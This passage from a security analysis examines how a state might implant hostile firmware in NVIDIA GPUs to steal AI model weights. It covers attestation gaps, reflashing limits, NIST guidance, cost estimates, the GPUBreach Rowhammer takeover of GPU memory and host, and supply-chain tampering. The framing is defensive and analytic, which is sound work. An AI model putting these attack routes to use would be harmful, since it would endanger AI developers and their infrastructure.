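| 1. Identity | The verifier checks a chain of five certificates and asks NVIDIA's online service whether it has revoked any | The device is a genuine NVIDIA GPU |
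| 2. Signing key | The GPU derives a key from its built-in secret and measurements of certain firmware, and its identity key vouches for the result | The signing key belongs to that GPU |
| 3. Report | The GPU signs 64 records, each with a hash (a short fingerprint) of a piece of firmware or a setting | Nobody altered the report after the GPU signed it |
| 4. Reference values | The verifier downloads NVIDIA's lists for the driver and card firmware named in the report, and checks their signatures | The lists are NVIDIA's |
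| 5. Comparison | The verifier compares the records with the permitted values | The measured firmware and settings are ones NVIDIA approved |

If every check succeeds, the customer can allow the GPU to start work. The procedure partly protects against a hostile host. The driver supplies three of the five certificates, including the one at the top of the chain. The verifier replaces that one with its own copy, because a compromised driver could otherwise supply a forged chain. NVIDIA's verifier also sends a new random number with each request, and the GPU includes it in the signed response, so an attacker cannot replay an old report.

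A successful result shows that the GPU loaded approved firmware, but not that the firmware is free of flaws or that nobody altered it while it was running. If an attacker exploits a bug in the GSP's firmware an hour after the GPU starts, the next report could still match NVIDIA's list, because the hashes describe the firmware as it was when it loaded.

*Peacock* (2026) makes the same criticism of signature checks on UEFI, the motherboard's start-up firmware, because attackers can manipulate components after the checks finish. It proposes software that monitors start-up and keeps a record that another machine can verify. A customer could not easily add something similar to an NVIDIA GPU, because the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

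Attestation still makes persistence harder. An implant that exists only in a running GPU's memory disappears when the power goes off, so the attacker has to exploit the bug again after each restart. If the attacker instead stores altered firmware on the card, the next attestation report may show a mismatch, unless the implant can also control the code that measures the firmware or signs the report.

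Old firmware is another weakness. The verifier looks up reference values for whichever version the GPU reports, so a genuine version with a known flaw might pass unless NVIDIA has withdrawn the reference file for that version. The owner should therefore also set a minimum version. NVIDIA both signs the firmware and publishes the reference values, so if someone forced or tricked the company into releasing a hostile update, that update could pass every step in the table.

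A GPU's report also doesn't cover the rest of the server, so the BMC, network cards and drives need their own checks. Some drives now support them. A NIST practice guide lists among its equipment three Seagate data-center drives with an interface for firmware attestation. The list doesn't show how well the interface resists an implant, but owners of such drives have an option that Raiu said most drives lacked in 2015.

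### Removing an implant

Reflashing, or writing clean firmware over the altered version, may not remove an implant, because the normal update function is often part of the firmware being replaced. An implant could discard the new file and report success, as iLOBleed did.

Tom's Hardware wrote that the owner of an infected drive could replace or reflash it, but thought only the manufacturer was equipped to do the reflashing. Fortune's *U.S. shadow group has embedded spyware in foreign computer networks* (2015) reported that the malware could survive even replacing the drive. Code stored only in the drive cannot do this, because it leaves the computer with the drive. But if the owner copied an infected operating system onto the new drive, the attackers could infect that drive too.

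Reflashing is more reliable when something other than the suspect firmware does the writing. A technician can connect equipment directly to the memory chip, or the server can use a separate, trusted controller. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* describes systems that halt startup if a component fails its check, then restore a "golden" image, a validated copy kept in secured memory. An implant that passes the check does not trigger this recovery.

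Overwriting all the code in a GPU card's storage should remove an implant stored there. Whether the attacker can reinstall it depends partly on how it was installed. NVIDIA can fix a flaw in updatable firmware, but not one in the permanent code of the FSP, the first processor to start on the GPU. Cleaning the GPUs would also achieve little if the attacker still controlled the host or the BMC and could reinstall the implant.

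Microchip, which makes root-of-trust controllers, warns in *Assets* that a recovery scheme that destroys the compromised firmware may also destroy information about the attack. Leaving a few suspect cards untouched would let investigators learn what the implant did and how to recognize it elsewhere.

### Official guidance

NIST's main guidance on these problems is *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, which Regenscheid published in final form in 2018 with contributions from NSA staff. NIST announced no revision in its *News & Updates* from 21 August to 2 December 2026, so the 2018 edition was probably still current then. Private companies can follow it voluntarily.

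The 2017 draft by Regenscheid requires a device that claims to detect corrupted firmware to check the code before running it. An attack on that code must not by itself disable the check. If the check fails, the device must be able to start a recovery.

To recover, the device needs access to an authentic copy of its firmware, either in protected local storage or from an outside source. If the copy comes from outside, the device must verify its signature before installing it. A simple device can rely on another component, such as the host, to perform these steps. The draft also recommends that administrators be able to force a recovery. This matters for spying implants because an owner may have good reason to suspect a device that has passed its checks.

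The provisions for telling the owner what happened are weaker. The draft recommends but does not require that devices be able to record and report corruption, and it allows a device to repair itself without notifying anyone. That is reasonable for the draft's stated purpose of keeping computers running after a destructive attack. But if a repair goes unreported, an AI company worried about espionage could miss the only sign of an attempt to steal its weights.

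NIST is also preparing guidance for AI data centers. It invited comments on a preliminary draft until 25 September 2026, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The alert suggests the draft could influence federal purchasing requirements and wider commercial practice. NIST had not announced a final version by 2 December.

### Illustration: replacing a cluster's GPUs

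Suppose the owner of NVIDIA's 9,216-GPU reference cluster finds an implant in one GPU and cannot establish how far it has spread. In March 2024, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNBC that a Blackwell GPU would cost $30,000 to $40,000. At those prices, replacement would cost:

| GPUs replaced | Number | At $30,000 each | At $40,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server | 8 | $240,000 | $320,000 |
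| One unit of 72 servers | 576 | $17.3 million | $23.0 million |
| Whole cluster | 9,216 | $276 million | $369 million |

These are rough figures. The B300 uses a later version of Blackwell, which may cost more, and the totals exclude labor, lost computing time and any suspect network cards.

Reflashing would be far cheaper. NVIDIA's normal update takes at most about two hours per server, so updating every server at once would lose the owner about two hours of work. If the owner didn't trust the normal update, technicians might be able to rewrite each card's memory chip directly. If each card took an hour, 20 technicians working 40-hour weeks would need about 12 weeks.

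The owner's cost therefore depends mostly on whether there is a trustworthy way to rewrite the firmware. Without one, the owner might replace the GPUs in the servers known to be infected and move the most valuable AI models off the rest. Replacing all 9,216 GPUs with new ones of the same type would remove any implants in the old cards, but the new cards would still have any flaw in the GPU's permanent code that the attacker had exploited.

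## Whether a state would choose accelerator firmware over easier routes

An intelligence agency could fund an attack on accelerator firmware, but it would have a reason to do so only if the attack provided something that a stolen password or a recruited employee could not.

### Reasons to pay for it

The NSA invested in firmware access when it thought the targets justified it. It built implants for servers, firewalls and routers as well as drives, and it was still planning to support more drives a few years after the catalog.

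The weights of a leading AI model are a target of that kind. The US research organization RAND explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that weights are the product of everything that went into training, including data, algorithms and computing power. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would avoid those costs and need only enough hardware to run the model and a description of its structure, which the thief might be able to work out from the weights.

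The states that might attack AI companies have large budgets. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft rules for protecting these companies from the most capable states. It assumes an operation by the equivalent of 1,000 experts, lasting several years and with a budget of up to $1 billion. Its main scenario is a company close to automating AI research, since a rival state would have strong reasons to steal the company's model or stop the company from using it.

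A cluster also suits a firmware attacker because its GPUs are usually identical, so one implant could run on all of them.

Better defenses elsewhere could make accelerator firmware more attractive to a state. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the strategic next step in protecting model weights. Once confidential computing blocks the host from reading GPU memory, the GPU's own firmware is one of the few places from which hostile code could still copy the weights.

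### Reasons to use something else

The Equation Group apparently used its drive module on only a few of its 500 or more known victims. One likely reason is that every use risks discovery. RAND makes this point about flaws in widely used products. Such flaws are easy to reuse, but one operation can expose a flaw and make it useless for others.

Stealing weights also requires less persistence than spying on a person. An agency that wants to read someone's correspondence for years needs an implant that survives a disk wipe, but a thief only has to copy a finished model once. Persistence would matter more to a state that wanted each new version of the model or the ability to sabotage the cluster later.

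A state has many simpler routes than accelerator firmware. RAND lists 38 ways to attack model weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building, and found that attackers had used the vast majority of them in the real world. One weak point can be enough, such as an extra copy of the weights that a company keeps on a poorly protected system.

RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. A recruiter can hide that they work for a foreign government. For example, an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might help someone who claims to want to slow it down.

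The table compares the main routes in general terms. The ratings are judgments based on the cases described so far, not measurements.

| Route | Cost to a state | Persistence | Risk of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Low | Until the owner changes them | Moderate, since logins leave records |
| Insider | Low to moderate, but recruitment takes time | As long as the person has access and cooperates | Moderate, since the person may report the approach |
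| Flaw in host software | Moderate | Usually ends when the owner reinstalls the system | Moderate, since security software runs on the host |
| Altered BMC firmware | Moderate to high | Survives a reinstalled system | Low until the implant communicates or does damage |
| Hardware added before delivery | High for each machine | Until someone removes it | Low, but the physical evidence remains |
| Altered accelerator firmware | High, because of signing | Survives a reinstalled system only if it is in the card's own storage | Low, unless attestation reveals a mismatch |

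Attackers often combine these routes. To alter a GPU's firmware remotely, an attacker would probably need control of the host first, as the Equation Group did with hard drives. That control would already give access to the weights unless confidential computing was on, so the implant would mainly help the attacker get back in after the owner had cleaned the server.

### GPUBreach

An attacker may also be able to take over a GPU without altering its firmware. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *GPUBreach* on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that some cloud companies also rent to customers. They used Rowhammer, an attack in which a program accesses certain rows of memory so quickly that electric charge leaks from neighboring rows and changes some of the stored bits.

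Earlier Rowhammer attacks on GPUs had only corrupted data, such as a model's weights. Lin and colleagues targeted the page tables, which determine what memory each program can use. NVIDIA GPUs keep these tables in the same memory as ordinary data. Once the right bit was changed, the attacker's program could edit its own table and give itself access to all of the GPU's memory.

The researchers used this access to steal encryption keys from another program and copy a language model's weights. They also altered a single branch in NVIDIA's mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of AI models from as much as 80 percent to zero.

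They then used the GPU to take over the host. The IOMMU did not block the attack because NVIDIA's driver trusts some data in host memory that the GPU is allowed to write. By corrupting this data, the researchers triggered bugs in the driver and gained full administrator control. According to BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer*, similar attacks from around the same time worked only with the IOMMU switched off.

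GPUBreach requires much less access than the 2017 firmware attack by Zhu and colleagues. The attacker only needs to run an ordinary program on the GPU, which any customer who rents one can do.

However, Lin and colleagues ran the attack with the card's error correction switched off. They found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with it off by default. Error correction can slow these cards by up to 10 percent and uses 6 percent of their memory, which gives owners a reason to leave it off. Server GPUs mostly use HBM, a different type of memory on which nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer. NVIDIA's security notice suggests that several GPU generations, including Blackwell, may be affected, but GPUBreach is still only weak evidence that someone could attack a frontier cluster this way.

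The changed bits do not survive a restart either. An attacker who wanted lasting access would have to use control of the host to install something else, which could be ordinary spyware.

### Occasions for tampering

A state could also tamper with a GPU before it reaches its owner. Shipments carry the customer's name, so an agency can single out the target's order, as the NSA did with network equipment. A state could even buy the supplier. RAND cites the example of Crypto AG, a Swiss cipher-machine maker that the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought. The purchase gave them access to classified information from dozens of countries over many decades.

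Someone at the factory that assembles the servers could tamper with many machines before the buyer can record what clean ones look like. Tampering this early is less selective, unless the factory knows which customer will get each server. An attacker could also alter the chip itself at an earlier stage, and rewriting firmware could not remove that change. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a hardware backdoor added during manufacturing could bypass all other security mechanisms.

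Repairs offer smaller but more frequent opportunities to tamper with hardware. A large cluster needs a regular supply of replacement cards, and outside technicians may install them. RAND cites a Yahoo News report that the operation behind Stuxnet set up several front companies to get one mechanic into Iran's Natanz enrichment plant with a USB stick. If the report is right, a state put considerable effort into arranging a single maintenance visit.

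An attacker who rents a cloud server gets legitimate access to its GPU but has little choice of victim, since the cloud company decides who uses the server next. A company that reserves a whole cluster for years is also hard to reach this way, because few other customers use its machines.

An attacker cannot simply install altered firmware on an NVIDIA GPU in any of these situations, because the signature checks still apply. An attacker with physical access to the server might find it easier to alter the BMC or add a small piece of hardware.

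### Cost per machine and cost per target

A rough calculation shows how much an attacker gains from a cluster's identical GPUs. The earlier estimate put the cost of implants for 12 families of hard drive at about $7 million. Suppose that each family is in ten valuable computers and that each computer belongs to a different target. Suppose also that an implant for one accelerator costs as much as all the drive implants together, and that five AI companies each have one cluster of 1,152 servers with that accelerator. A way past the signature check costs $10 million in this calculation, the figure from the discussion of signing. The calculation leaves out the cost of reaching each target and getting the data out.

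| | Twelve drive families | One accelerator model, unsigned firmware | One accelerator model, signed firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | $7 million | $7 million | $7 million |
| Getting past the signature check | $0 | $0 | $10 million |
| Valuable machines reached | 120 | 5,760 | 5,760 |
| Cost per machine | $58,000 | $1,200 | $3,000 |
| Separate targets | 120 | 5 | 5 |
| Cost per target | $58,000 | $1.4 million | $3.4 million |

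Per target, the accelerator with unsigned firmware costs about 24 times as much as the drives. Accelerators look cheaper per machine, even with signing, but many servers in a cluster may hold the same model, and a thief needs only one copy.

For theft, identical GPUs make the implant more useful but not much cheaper. The attacker does not have to predict which servers will run the model, because the same implant works on all of them. The cost per machine matters more for sabotage, because the attacker would have to disable many servers to slow a cluster down significantly.

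The drive figure also depends heavily on how often the agency uses the tool. If it used the whole set on only five computers, the cost per computer would be $1.4 million, the same as the cost per AI company in the unsigned case.

Firmware signing more than doubles the total cost of an accelerator implant, and it could also shorten the implant's useful life. If NVIDIA found and fixed the flaw used to bypass signing after the first theft, the attacker would have spent the full $17 million to steal from one company. A flaw in the GPU's permanent code would last longer.

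Even $17 million is less than 2 percent of the budget that Thiergart and colleagues assume, and less than a tenth of the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra, so the price alone would not stop a leading state. RAND adds that such a state spends much less on one more attack than the attack's full development cost, because it maintains and reuses its tools. An agency that already had a working GPU implant would mainly weigh the cost of the operation and the risk of losing the tool.

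A state would therefore probably try credentials, insiders and host software before accelerator firmware. It would have the most reason to use firmware against a company that had closed those routes, or to keep a way back into a cluster after the owner had found and removed everything else.

### What RAND and its successors expect

RAND's study is based on interviews with more than 30 experts, including government security staff and people at leading AI companies. It lists GPUs and chip-embedded code among the equipment an attacker could target through suppliers. None of its real-world examples of such attacks is an accelerator implant. They include the SolarWinds software attack, firmware vulnerabilities at the hardware maker Gigabyte and alleged Chinese tampering with server hardware.

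The experts disagreed widely about how feasible supply chain attacks were. They agreed less about what the most capable states could do than about what weaker attackers could do. But many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't check this, but it is another reason not to infer much from the lack of known accelerator implants.

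RAND's highest security level, SL5, would protect a company against most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states, but RAND judged in 2024 that reaching it was not yet possible. Among other measures, a company would have to develop its hardware internally or buy it only from an extremely reliable source. Most AI companies depend on NVIDIA or another chip designer, so they would have to decide whether that supplier was reliable enough. The experts disagreed about the goal itself, and some thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of these states.

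Thiergart and colleagues turned RAND's SL5 into more specific requirements in March 2026. Before accepting a delivery, a company would test a sample of the accelerators to confirm that they reject unsigned firmware, produce valid attestation reports and block the host from accessing their memory. It would also inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterward, using methods such as X-rays. Chip makers would have to protect against tampering from the design stage onward.

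Sample testing would show that the security features work, but it could miss a few altered cards or hostile firmware that NVIDIA had signed. Thiergart and colleagues also identify gaps in current products. Memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depends partly on a protected environment in the host's processor, and manufacturers' threat models exclude physical attacks.

The draft's most useful measure against a GPU implant may be to keep the weights in an isolated part of a network, with no outside connections, and physically limit how fast data can leave. At 10 kilobytes per second, for example, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than three years. The limit does not depend on firmware and would apply equally to an implant, an insider and a stolen password, but it would not prevent sabotage or the theft of a short key. It could also be inconvenient, and RAND's experts argued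 heatedly over whether a company could limit the output of systems that hold weights without severely harming legitimate work.

A later RAND report applies the same approach to algorithmic insights, the ideas that make AI models better or cheaper to train. It identifies 44 ways to attack them and describes them as harder to protect than weights because they are spread across a company. A state with enough computing power might prefer to steal these ideas and train its own model. It would have little need for a GPU implant, since an employee can remember an idea and explain it to someone else.

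### Whether AI has changed the price

AI could reduce the work of understanding firmware, which took attackers the most effort with hard drives. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown flaws and write code to exploit them. The company gave NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco and others access so that they could secure their own products. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*, Anthropic and its partners later found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities.

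Fixing the flaws has taken longer than finding them. Claude Mythos flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Outside companies checked 1,900 of these and confirmed 1,726. By 22 May, developers had received 1,596 reports, but only 97 fixes were in place. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the small number of patches "weird" and criticized Anthropic for not releasing details. The outside checks are good evidence that most of the flagged flaws are real, so the delay gives attackers with similar models time to find and use them.

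These projects publish their source code, while GPU firmware is closed. The clearest evidence from firmware is the UEFI flaw that Google's and Anthropic's models found. An attacker studying a GPU could also start with the GSP's main firmware, which NVIDIA distributes with its driver.

If AI cut the engineering cost in the table by 90 percent, the total for a signed accelerator would fall from $17 million to $10.7 million, or about $2.1 million per target. Most of that would go toward getting past the signature check, which AI might also make cheaper. AI may have a larger effect on which states can attempt such an attack, because a state without firmware specialists may now be able to use AI for some of their work.

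AI can also help defenders show that certain flaws are absent. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude converted existing tests into mathematical statements and proved that the programs would not crash. A proof covers every input within stated limits, while ordinary testing tries only some of them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs came to about 180 million lines and that the project found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

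The code was compiled for RISC-V, the processor design that NVIDIA uses for the controllers in its GPUs. NVIDIA could try similar proofs on its own firmware, starting with the permanent start-up code. These could rule out many of the memory errors that attackers exploit to run their own code.

The project did not go that far. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover particular entry points in each library, inputs under 64 megabytes and a simplified model of a Linux computer. Firmware controls hardware directly, so NVIDIA would need a different model. Tolmach and Klaus emphasize in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that a proof holds only for its own model and specification. They work for a company that sells verification, but the limitation is real. A proof that assumes the processor works correctly does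 not cover an attacker who disturbs its voltage, and no proof about the code protects against a stolen signing key.

Proving the permanent code correct would also protect only future GPUs. Meanwhile, attackers can use AI to search for flaws in the chips that AI companies already own.
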